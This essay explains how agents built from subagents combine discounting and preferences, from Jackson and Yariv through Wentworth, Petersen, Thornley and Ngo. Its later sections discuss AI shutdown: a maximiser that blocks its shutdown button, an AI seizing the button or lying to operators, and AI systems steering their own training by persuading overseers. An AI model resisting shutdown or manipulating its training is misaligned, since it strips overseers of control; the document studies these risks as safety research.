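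The reversal happens because the impatient part hardly values distant rewards. It has half the influence over what happens now, but when the whole agent compares rewards several periods away, nearly all the remaining value comes from the patient part. The last column of the table therefore rises towards 0.9.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens whenever a whole adds up the utilities of parts that value rewards alike but differ in patience. If the parts' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give a reward delayed by t is exactly 1/(1 + t), the same as for the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 in the earlier examples. Two parts are enough to produce the beta-delta formula if one cares only about the present and the other discounts exponentially. Some researchers have built learning agents that combine many discount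 rates in a similar way.

This explains the dieter's reversals differently from Ainslie, who thinks hyperbolic discounting creates the rival interests. Here, adding up the rival parts produces the hyperbola. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time. But both explanations can lead to the same discount curve, so measuring how someone discounts won't show which is right. The brain studies don't favour separate parts either.

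### Why averaging is not to blame

Jackson and Yariv prove that, on their definition of consistency, neither a weighted sum nor any other method can combine different degrees of patience without causing reversals. If the whole respects unanimity, judges the future in the same way at every date, and never changes its ranking of two series of rewards when both are delayed by the same amount, and the parts all have different discount factors, then one part must dominate, meaning that the whole has the same preferences as that part.

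The proof starts from a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a whole like this must discount exponentially with a single discount factor. The rest of the proof shows that this factor must belong to one of the parts.

Suppose our two parts, with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, try to compromise on 0.7. Now offer the whole a change to its plans that adds 48 to what it gets now, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after. The parts and the whole value the change like this:

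| | Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient part | 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| Impatient part | 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| Whole | 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both parts want the change and the whole refuses it, so the whole doesn't respect unanimity. The impatient part wants the extra 48 now, and the patient part wants the extra 100 later. For the whole, the loss in the middle outweighs the two gains combined. We can design a similar change for any compromise between the two parts' discount factors.

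A discount factor above 0.9 or below 0.5 fails more obviously. With a factor of 0.95, the whole would give up 92 now for 100 next period, because the later reward is worth 95 to it. The patient part values the later reward at 90 and the impatient part at 50, so both would refuse. The whole's discount factor must therefore be 0.9 or 0.5. Jackson and Yariv use a longer series of rewards to show that the whole must also value each reward, when it arrives, exactly as the part with the same discount factor does.

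The theorem applies only when the parts differ in patience. If they are equally patient, the whole can average their utilities and stay consistent, even if one part wants ice cream and the other wants salad. The proof also needs more than two periods, because a single choice between now and later gives the parts no way to gain both early and late.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three parts have discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 and vote by majority on three plans. Plan A is the status quo. Plan B adds 1 now, takes away 6 next period and adds 6 the period after. Plan C adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3 over the same periods.

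| Discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. This is the same kind of cycle that Bales's board ends up in, even though the three parts disagree only about patience. The part with middling patience loses the vote between A and B, so it doesn't decide every vote the way a centrist voter often does in politics.

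### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's preferences. They asked 60 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to act as planners. Each planner made 38 choices between payments to a group of three, which affected other participants' pay but not the planner's own.

Coloured tokens stood for rewards at different dates, so nobody had to wait for money. The researchers gave group members different degrees of patience by making the "later" tokens worth less to some than to others. This ensured that the members were consistent, so any inconsistency came from the planners.

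In one pair of choices, one group member had a discount factor of 0.2 and another had 0.9. The planner could give the group 105 immediately or 160 one period later. The earlier reward was worth 105 to each of these two members, and the later one was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient member. The earlier reward therefore had the higher total for the two members, 210 to 176. When both rewards came one period later, the later one had the higher total, 136 to 116. The third member's payoff was 80 in every case.

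More than a third of the planners chose the earlier reward in the first of these choices and the later reward in the second. Across all such pairs, three quarters of the planners were biased towards the present, and only one of the 60 was consistent. Random choices would almost never have produced so many present-biased planners. Just under a third seemed to care only about the total, and the rest also tried to limit inequality. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reported these results.

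This is good evidence that people who try to be fair to a mixed group make choices that look like present bias, but weaker evidence about what happens inside one person. The planners saw what each option was worth to everyone and could compare the totals deliberately. There is no reason to assume a brain combines its parts' goals the same way.

### Letting the weights depend on the date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines different properties. They separate three:

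- Time consistency: the whole later carries out the plan it prefers now.
- Time invariance: the whole ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: at any one moment, moving two series of rewards further away by the same amount doesn't change which one the whole prefers.

Any two of these imply the third. A whole that takes account of parts with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, as the averaging example shows, so it must lack either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so they conclude that the whole must be time-inconsistent. But if the whole's preferences can depend on the calendar date, it can carry out its plans without a dictator.

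Each part's weight at a given date must be proportional to its starting weight multiplied by its discount factor once for every period that has passed. With equal starting weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the more patient part has 64% of the total weight after one period, 76% after two and 95% after five.

The earlier plan was to refuse 10 at period 2 and wait for 13.5 at period 3. With the new weights, the whole at period 2 values a reward one period away at about 0.81 of its full value. It therefore values the 13.5 at 10.9, which is more than 10, so it waits as planned. With equal weights, it would have valued the 13.5 at 9.45 and taken the 10.

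This has the same form as Critch's rule, with the discount factor replacing the probability that a part gave to the evidence. Jackson and Yariv point out that discount factors weight future dates much as probabilities weight possible states of the world. In both cases the parts agree on a plan at the start, and the parts' weights then have to shift for the whole to keep to it.

A drawback of this consistency is that the whole can choose differently between the same options on different dates. At period 0, it takes 10 immediately over 13.5 a period later, but at period 2 it waits for the 13.5. An observer who knew the starting date could fit one fixed utility function to everything the whole did. To an observer who didn't know that date, the whole would seem to become more patient with age.

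The parts also have to permanently accept the original division of influence. Millner and Heal illustrate this with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-consistent planner leaves things as they are. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, sees that Bertha has more money than Ada, and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their wealth equal again.

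Most people would think that unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already had her share. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to giving each twin a fixed weight and judging her life as a whole, including what she has already enjoyed. The impatient part loses influence over time because the plan gave it what it wanted early on.

Millner and Heal also imagine a country that has found a large oil deposit, where each generation decides how much to extract. The people alive today are not bound by what earlier generations agreed, and they will probably weigh their own opinions much as earlier generations weighed theirs. Time invariance is therefore a more realistic assumption here than for a fixed group like the twins, and plans will change.

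A person could resemble either case. If the dieter's parts last for years, they are like the twins and could in principle keep to an early agreement. If the dieter is a series of momentary selves, each acting on its motives that evening, those selves are more like the generations with their oil. Ainslie's account has some of both, since the interests he describes last but only the motives of the moment control what the person does.

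Millner and Heal also dispute what the laboratory results mean. Jackson and Yariv's planners made one-off choices, some about earlier dates and some about later ones. None of them had the chance to change the rest of a plan after seeing its first part carried out. The experiment therefore showed that their preferences were not stationary, but it didn't test whether they would have broken their plans.

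A 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues gives some support for date-dependent weights. They strongly rejected a model in which households act like a consistent planner with fixed weights. But the households' spending often fit a model in which each member's weight changes as time consistency requires. This suggests that some couples keep to something like an original division, although a good fit to past spending doesn't show that they ever agreed to one.

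A household can hold its members to such a division, for example with separate bank accounts or the threat of an argument. The dieter's impatient part would need a similar restraint. At period 2 it still values the immediate 10 at 10 and the delayed 13.5 at only 6.75. If it can regain its original half of the weight, the dieter as a whole will take the 10.

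## Vetoes and contracts between subagents

An agreement between an agent's parts lasts only if something stops each part from breaking it. The simplest safeguard is a veto, which lets a part block any change that would leave it worse off. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system run by vetoes can avoid money pumps without having a utility function. In 2023 he argued that capable subagents would not remain in such a system, because they can do better by making contracts with each other.

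### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth imagines a committee that changes its pizza order only if no member objects. One of its two members cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. If the current order is plain cheese, the committee will add either topping and later the other. But it will never swap one topping for the other, because one member would object.

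These preferences are incomplete, like those of the person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Thornley's agent may take either of two options it can't rank, but Wentworth's committee keeps the one it already has.

A swindler can't pump money out of this committee. Suppose a series of trades brought it back to its original pizza with a dollar less. At least one member would be worse off for losing the dollar. But that member would have vetoed any trade that left them worse off, so the series couldn't have happened. Bales's board lacks this protection because two of its members can outvote the third at every step.

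Conversely, such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The committee has two members for each pair of options that the agent leaves unranked. Both members rank every option and respect all the agent's preferences, but they put the two options in that pair in opposite orders. All the members therefore agree on exactly what the agent prefers.

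This method usually gives more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. If the preferences are complete, it is one, because a single utility function is enough. For the pizza committee, it is two. Suppose instead that there are three toppings, and an agent always accepts an extra topping but never gives one up. For each topping, some member must prefer a pizza with only that topping to a pizza with only the other two. No member can do this for two different toppings, because each member also always wants more toppings, and its ranking would be cyclic. The committee therefore needs three members. With infinitely many options, a committee may need infinitely many members.

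A single process that is reluctant to swap would behave the same way as a committee, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences contains one. Wentworth guesses that an AI with a complete map of a human brain would find something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one. He also left uncertainty out of the argument.

Vetoes explain the dieter's behavior poorly. If the part that cares about weight could block any change, the ice cream would stay in the freezer. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly suggested that unanimity describes a unified mind better than an ordinary one, in which groups of subagents struggle for control. Another replied that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision count. Although that is more realistic, it doesn't explain why the part that cares about weight can block the ice cream in the morning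 but not in the evening.

### Why a market may have no utility function

Some choices look inconsistent because they depend on something an observer can't see, which Wentworth calls hidden state. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No ranking of the two cities fits both choices. But we can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. He can't go directly from one to the other, so he never shows a preference between them. The preferences are then incomplete but free of cycles, and a committee can represent them.

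Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. They are hard to exploit, but a market's choices depend on who owns what, as well as on the total amount of each good. The AI researcher Nate Soares illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which combines a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky with a later conversation between Wentworth and Soares, and retells both in Soares's own words. (Wentworth said that it did not misrepresent him in any important way.) Two people trade peppers and mushrooms. Their preferences are equivalent to these utility functions, where p and m are the peppers and mushrooms each person owns:

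Alice: 2 log p + log m

Bob: log p + 2 log m

Suppose the market contains 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms, and an outsider offers it 20 peppers for 20 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts because she cares more about peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses, but he would make the opposite trade. The totals and the offer are the same in both cases, so no utility function over the totals can predict what the market does.

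Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. Wentworth sees no reason for competition to remove it. Competition selects against systems that waste resources, but a system can have path-dependent preferences without wasting resources.

### The gains that vetoes give up

Soares replied that a market can have preferences about who gets what, rather than about totals. Wentworth answered that such a market still wouldn't behave like a single maximiser. Suppose someone offers the market two trades. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, even though accepting both would have gained Alice 2 peppers and left Bob even.

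So a system can be safe from money pumps and still pass up a sure gain. Soares thinks competent traders wouldn't let this happen. Alice and Bob could accept both trades, and Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than before. Even if they can't pay each other, they can both benefit by agreeing in advance. Suppose the market is equally likely to make either of two offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

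Wentworth partly conceded, but doubted that the pancreas and the thalamus would start making side trades of energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still disagreed about which of these systems are informative about human minds and AI.

### A contract over pizza

Later in 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell turned Soares's point into a general argument against their own side in *Why Not Subagents?*, and credited him with the idea. Suppose a committee has two members, Dana and Eli, whose tastes we can represent with these illustrative utilities:

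| Pizza | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 |

Dana and Eli both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but nobody offers them that swap. They can swap mushroom for anchovy, which Dana vetoes, or anchovy for pepperoni, which Eli vetoes.

Suppose the kitchen sends a mushroom pizza on 75% of evenings and an anchovy pizza on the other 25%, and the committee can make one swap each evening. The table compares three policies.

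| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Dana's average | Eli's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto every swap | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Accept every swap | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Randomised contract | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the contract, Dana and Eli always swap anchovy for pepperoni. When the kitchen sends mushroom, they draw lots and swap it for anchovy one time in three. Each kind of swap then happens on 25% of evenings, so they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni in effect replaces mushroom on 25% of evenings. Both gain whatever their exact utilities, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They need the lottery because accepting every swap would leave Dana worse off than the vetoes did.

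With the contract in place, the committee acts like a single maximiser. If we add up the utilities, giving Dana's twice the weight of Eli's, pepperoni scores 5, and mushroom and anchovy score 2 each. An agent with those utilities would always swap anchovy for pepperoni, and wouldn't mind how often it swapped mushroom for anchovy.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to become a single maximiser. As long as vetoes make the subagents miss an opportunity that would help them all, they can gain from another contract. When no such opportunities remain, their joint plan is Pareto efficient, and by Critch's theorem it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole is coherent, whereas here the subagents have a reason to make it coherent. They can still have different goals. Dana dislikes anchovy as much as before, and accepts it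 on some evenings only because of what she gets on others.

### What the contract depends on

Either member may want to break the contract once they know what the kitchen has sent. If it has sent mushroom and the lottery requires a swap, Dana would rather keep the mushroom. If it has sent anchovy, Eli would rather keep that.

Foresight isn't enough to solve this. Suppose the committee can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni in one evening. Dana can see that Eli will veto the second swap, so she vetoes the first. They get to pepperoni only if Eli can give up his veto in advance.

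The interests Ainslie describes have no court to enforce contracts between them, as companies do. The closest thing they have to a contract is a personal rule, which works only while the person expects to keep it. Soares thinks agents with a better theory of decision-making could make such deals even without being able to pay each other. Very capable AI systems may be able to do this, but we have little reason to expect it of a dieter's appetites.

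The members also need similar enough beliefs. Suppose Dana is 90% sure the kitchen will send mushroom tonight, and Eli thinks the chance is 50%. No contract made from these two swaps will appeal to both of them. Dana will agree only if they swap mushroom for anchovy less than about 22% as readily as they swap anchovy for pepperoni, and Eli will agree only if that figure is more than 50%. Other disagreements make contracts more attractive, as with Critch's cake. But the members' influence then shifts as they find out who was right, so the committee won't have fixed preferences over pizzas.

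Contracts also take effort to negotiate, which may not be worthwhile when Dana and Eli each gain only 0.25 on an average evening. They may disagree about the terms too. If they always swap anchovy for pepperoni, they can swap mushroom for anchovy anywhere between one time in six and two times in three, and both will do better than with vetoes. Dana prefers the low end of that range and Eli prefers the high end. Soares suggests that agents could settle such disputes with a shared idea of fairness, such as giving each a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. Dana and Eli would then swap mushroom for anchovy five times in twelve.

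Private information can also prevent a good bargain. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed trade between a buyer and a seller who each know privately how much an item is worth to them. If either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. The seller has a reason to exaggerate the item's value and the buyer has a reason to understate it. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even under the unsubsidised procedure with the highest average gains from trade, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher. This happens 28% of the time, although both could gain from a trade 50% of the time.

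The pizza contract avoids this problem because Dana and Eli need to know only how often each pizza arrives and how the other ranks them. Most bargains also require knowing how much each side cares. When a person's comfort-loving part offers to give up dessert in return for skipping a run, the deal helps both parts only if each cares enough about what it would get, so both have a reason to exaggerate. The theorem is less of a problem for software modules if their designer can read each one's goals directly.

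### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences. Their committee is myopic. It judges each swap separately and keeps what it has unless the swap suits every member. Under the policy in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent only has to avoid options worse than one it has already turned down. A single agent with the committee's preferences has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so it could trade mushroom for anchovy under this policy.

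Sami Petersen developed this objection into a formal result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He started from a rule that Bradley (2015) called Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following this rule discards every option that is worse than another, then any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applied the rule to whole plans and added that the agent must not follow a plan that was worse than another one available earlier.

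Suppose an agent with the committee's preferences has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni, so it can end up with any of the three. Petersen's rule rules out keeping the mushroom, because the agent could have pepperoni, which it prefers. The rule allows the other two plans, and neither leaves the agent with a worse pizza than it could have had.

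Petersen proves that an agent that follows his rule and plans ahead in a suitable way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about some events. Its preferences can be incomplete, and even intransitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

The agent might still come to act as if it had a complete ranking, which researchers call trammelling. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have chosen the water.

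Future choices can reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences. When all three pizzas are available, the agent above takes pepperoni or anchovy. If it were indifferent between those two, it would always choose an improved anchovy pizza, say with extra cheese, over the same pepperoni. If it had a preference gap, it might still choose the pepperoni.

Options the agent didn't expect can close some of these gaps. Suppose it turns down pepperoni for anchovy, and someone then unexpectedly offers it mushroom. It has to keep the anchovy, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it turned down. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. If the agent can compare options only within groups, such as pizzas with anchovy and pizzas without, it always remains free to choose at least one option from each group. His proof doesn't cover cases that combine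 unexpected options with chance events.

### Whether the gaps survive in behaviour

Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to the start. On his reading, the agent first picks one acceptable plan, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The agent could have picked another plan, but that makes little difference to anyone who deals with it later.

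Wentworth was concerned with an AI that has a shutdown button. Its developers want it to work towards better results without using any resources to cause or prevent its own shutdown. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), he explains that this behaviour requires incomplete preferences, which the randomised contract could make complete. In the pizza example, anchovy corresponds to a shutdown, mushroom to a worse result without one, and pepperoni to a better result without one. An AI that followed the pizza contract would sometimes press the button itself and sometimes stop people from pressing it. It would shut down as often as before, but not when its developers wanted it to.

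Petersen answered that an agent with several acceptable plans has no reason to make any of them more likely, and that Thornley's full proposal adds further conditions to prevent interference with the button. Wentworth then distinguished the preferences that go into a decision rule from those an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. The second kind matters for the button, so a new rule helps only if the gaps remain in the agent's behaviour. He also suspected that small examples make gaps look more stable than they are, because such examples leave out most of the trades a real environment offers. Petersen's theorems apply to decisions of any finite size, so size alone doesn't undermine them. Whether the gaps remain in behaviour was left open, though Wentworth said he was reasonably optimistic.

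Petersen's result refutes the claim that an agent must have a utility function to avoid dominated strategies. It is weaker evidence that a committee of real subagents would stay divided. In the 75% and 25% example, Petersen's rule lets a single agent eat anchovy every night, because no other plan is at least as good for Eli. But Dana would never sign a contract like that, since she does better with vetoes. Real subagents bargain from what they would get without a deal, so they have reason to settle on something closer to the contract. Petersen sees collusion as the first major obstacle to getting incomplete preferences by combining subagents.

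### Incomplete preferences by design

Thornley wants developers to deliberately train AI to have incomplete preferences. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proposes that an AI should have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time. If shutdown comes at noon either way, it might prefer earning $2 to earning $1, but it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, however much it would earn in each case.

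An AI with complete preferences can't be like this. If it prefers earning $2 to $1 by midnight, it can't be indifferent between each of these outcomes and the same noon shutdown. So it will sometimes have a reason to delay or bring forward its shutdown.

Thornley gives an example in which an AI can either leave the button alone or block it. Blocking makes a late shutdown more likely but reduces the AI's utility by 1 unit.

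| Choice | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block it | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the shutdown button, even though leaving it alone gives 1 more unit of utility whether the shutdown is early or late. Thornley wants the AI to prefer any option that does at least as well as the alternative for every shutdown time, and better for at least one. This rule, which he calls the Timestep Dominance Principle, rules out blocking here.

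To train such an AI, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2025 Thornley showed that, under some extra conditions, the AI would maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of shutdown at each time. He also argued that the AI could use resolute choice to avoid money pumps, and so would have no reason to complete its preferences.

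The Timestep Dominance Principle prevents an AI from resisting shutdown only when resisting would make the AI do worse at its task. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an AI with idle computing time could seize the shutdown button without doing any less work. It might also find that lying to its operators takes fewer resources than collecting accurate data for them. Leaving the button alone would then give no better result at any shutdown time, so the principle would give the AI no reason to leave it alone.

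## Coalitions that do not merge into one maximiser

The pizza contract makes a divided committee act like a single maximiser. Richard Ngo doubts that capable subagents usually end up this way. He describes an agent as a coalition of subagents, which keep their separate goals and settle conflicts through procedures that each has reason to trust.

### The coalitional frame

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, responds to a prediction that an AI system's goals will become more systematic as it gets smarter, until it pursues one simple goal at the expense of everything else. He argues that AI systems may resist this, because an agent that changes its goals will stop working towards the old ones. But goals can't stay completely fixed. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven. If they come to think there are no souls and no heaven, they can drop the goal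 or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. To keep the goal exactly as it was, they would have to keep working out what to do if God existed after all.

Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent balances these pressures:

- Its goals act like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
- It also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, which has to bargain with the others.
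- Outside incentives don't dictate what the agent does, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

On this view, a simple goal can keep its influence after other goals become much more sophisticated, because it secured that influence early.

Ngo raises objections to all three assumptions. Researchers disagree about whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, so it is even more speculative to assume that their parts do. He finds this plausible for a part as large as a worldview, but less so for smaller ones. The second assumption may seem wrong for neural networks, because training changes them whether or not their goals have agreed. Ngo replies that AI systems may come to influence their own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

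The third assumption raises the question of what would make an agreement binding. An early version of an agent may make a promise that later requires a large sacrifice, and it may not be smart enough to predict whether its successor will keep that promise. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Like one of Ainslie's personal rules, such a promise holds only while the agent expects to go on keeping it. Ngo leaves the question for further research.

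### Why Ngo rejects a weighted sum

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has more weight gets all the cake. If their weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide who has more weight, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out. Ngo concludes that such a merger can't protect each side's interests afterwards, which makes it risky when the two sides can't foresee every situation.

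As with Critch's robot, each side can also gain by lying about what it wants. Ngo therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each part does best by being honest. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly, and neither has to report how much they like cake.

Ngo suggests different procedures for different tasks. The parts could combine their beliefs in a prediction market, where they trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A part can profit by correcting a price it thinks is wrong. Choosing actions is harder, because a complex plan usually fails unless one part controls every step. For this, Ngo suggests an auction in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A part that wins by bidding more than the reward it expects should expect a net loss.

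Neither method settles disagreements about values, because no later event shows which part was right. Ngo favours voting on these. Under random ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for choosing between moral views, the agent draws one vote at random and follows it.

Suppose the dieter's diet and taste parts have equal votes. The diet part rates salad at 1 and ice cream at 0, and the taste part does the reverse. If each votes for its favourite, each has an even chance of getting it, so its expected score is 0.5. Both do better by voting for yoghurt, which the diet part rates at 0.6 and the taste part at 0.7. Ngo expects parts to form coalitions by making compromises like this one.

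However, the compromise is a prisoner's dilemma. If the diet part votes for yoghurt, the taste part can expect 0.85 by still voting for ice cream, and the diet part then expects only 0.3. Because random ballots reward honest voting, they give the parts no reason to keep to a compromise. Ngo also notes that parts would have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

### Whether an efficient coalition is a maximiser anyway

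The main reply to Ngo is that two agents planning to merge would reject an inefficient merger, and by Critch's theorem any efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The agents need to bargain only over the weights.

On this view, the cake example makes weighted sums look bad only because Alice and Bob value every slice equally. Suppose instead that each person's utility is the square root of their share. With equal weights, the merged agent gives them half each. With weights of 2 to 1 in Alice's favour, it gives her 80%.

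Even the original Alice and Bob can gain from merging. Suppose a fixed budget buys two cakes for one of them but only one for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes are cheaper. If they split the budget evenly, one gets a whole cake and the other gets half, so each expects 0.75 of a cake. If they agree in advance to spend the whole budget on the one whose cakes are cheaper, each expects a whole cake.

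Ngo accepts the arithmetic but thinks such deals are fragile. Alice and Bob each have a reason to misreport what their cake costs, and whoever learns that they will get no more cake has a reason to leave the deal. An outsider could also offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

He compares the situation to a marriage in which each person makes some of the decisions. If they can't always talk first, some of their choices will conflict, which is inefficient. One of them could decide everything while taking the other's interests into account, but the other would have to trust them to keep doing so. Most people would rather keep some power and accept some inefficiency, much as democracies do.

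A commenter answered that AI systems might not need this kind of trust. They could jointly build a successor, check that it ran the agreed program, and give it their resources. Ngo replied that this works if their goals are written explicitly in their programs, but not if they are hidden inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. An agent might also change its own goals first to improve its bargaining position, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets no cake.

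The computer science PhD student Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objects to defining a coalition by incentive compatibility, which requires that honesty be each part's best policy. Suppose the parts would bid less than their true values in an auction. We can add a device that asks each part for its true value and makes the lower bid on its behalf. Honesty is now each part's best policy, although the outcome hasn't changed. Economists call the general version of this the revelation principle. It means that requiring honesty hardly narrows down which coalitions count as agents.

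Sudhir also thinks Ngo confuses outcomes with the procedures that produce them. A weighted sum describes an outcome, and a group may reach that outcome without anyone reporting a utility function. A competitive market, for instance, is efficient under ideal conditions. Sudhir would call a group a coalitional agent to the extent that its procedures produce efficient outcomes, and would say internal friction makes it less of one.

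This is a good objection to Ngo's definition, but it doesn't solve the problem that worries him. Sudhir's ideal market assumes that nobody has private information, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result shows that private information can block efficient trades. When it does, the weighted sum is an ideal the parts can't reach. How far a real coalition falls short depends on how much its parts can hide from each other, and parts of one brain or program may be able to hide less than Alice and Bob can.

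### Leaders and base cases

Another critic argues that a coalition is unstable because its members may pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. Ngo replies that this is far from efficient. In the dieter's case, a random leader gives each part an expected 0.5, which is worse for both than yoghurt. He accepts that coalitions can collapse this way, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but he thinks those countries tend to be overtaken by others. This is a historical generalisation, and one commenter expects it to stop holding once AI can do most people's jobs.

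The same critic points out that close cooperation can hide the parts. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but to a casual observer it looks and acts like a single jellyfish. The better a coalition works, the less knowing about its members helps us predict what it does. Ngo's view would then be true of an agent's internal structure but of little use for predicting its behaviour.

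A further objection is that defining agents as groups of cooperating subagents never reaches a base case, because each subagent must contain subagents of its own. Some useful agents also seem to have no subagents. A basic chess engine, for example, searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, so it has one goal and no internal negotiation.

Ngo answers that the division ends at subagents that handle very simple tasks. One might exist only to pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He is willing to call these subagents utility maximisers of limited scope. He also expects a coalition to behave like an ideal maximiser if it becomes good enough at planning, but he thinks it would have to plan in the real world as precisely as the best engines play chess.

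So Ngo's claim is about agents between these extremes, which have to learn new concepts and can't calculate every consequence. One part of such an agent might produce a clever plan that another part can't analyse but expects to fail, because similar plans have failed before. He thinks the agent does better if the second part can object without first translating its experience into the first part's concepts. This is a plausible reason to keep several ways of thinking, but a weaker reason to give each its own goal, because a single planner could also consult several models of the world.

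### Parts as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) analyses mathematically when parts would benefit from forming a whole. It represents each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a language model's next word. The distribution represents both what the part wants and what it expects. For example, a hungry agent gives high probability to outcomes in which it eats.

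A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training rewards language models for giving real text a high log-probability. They consider two ways to combine the parts:

Linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P(o) is the whole's probability for outcome o, the weights β sum to 1, and Z rescales the results so that they also sum to 1. Linear pooling is like picking a part at random and letting it decide alone. Logarithmic pooling averages the parts' log-probabilities, so any part with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero.

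The logarithmic pool is based on a weighted sum of the parts' log-probabilities, which are their utilities. This makes it closer to the mergers that Ngo criticises than to his markets and votes. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, the combined agent picks outcomes at random, with higher-scoring outcomes more likely.

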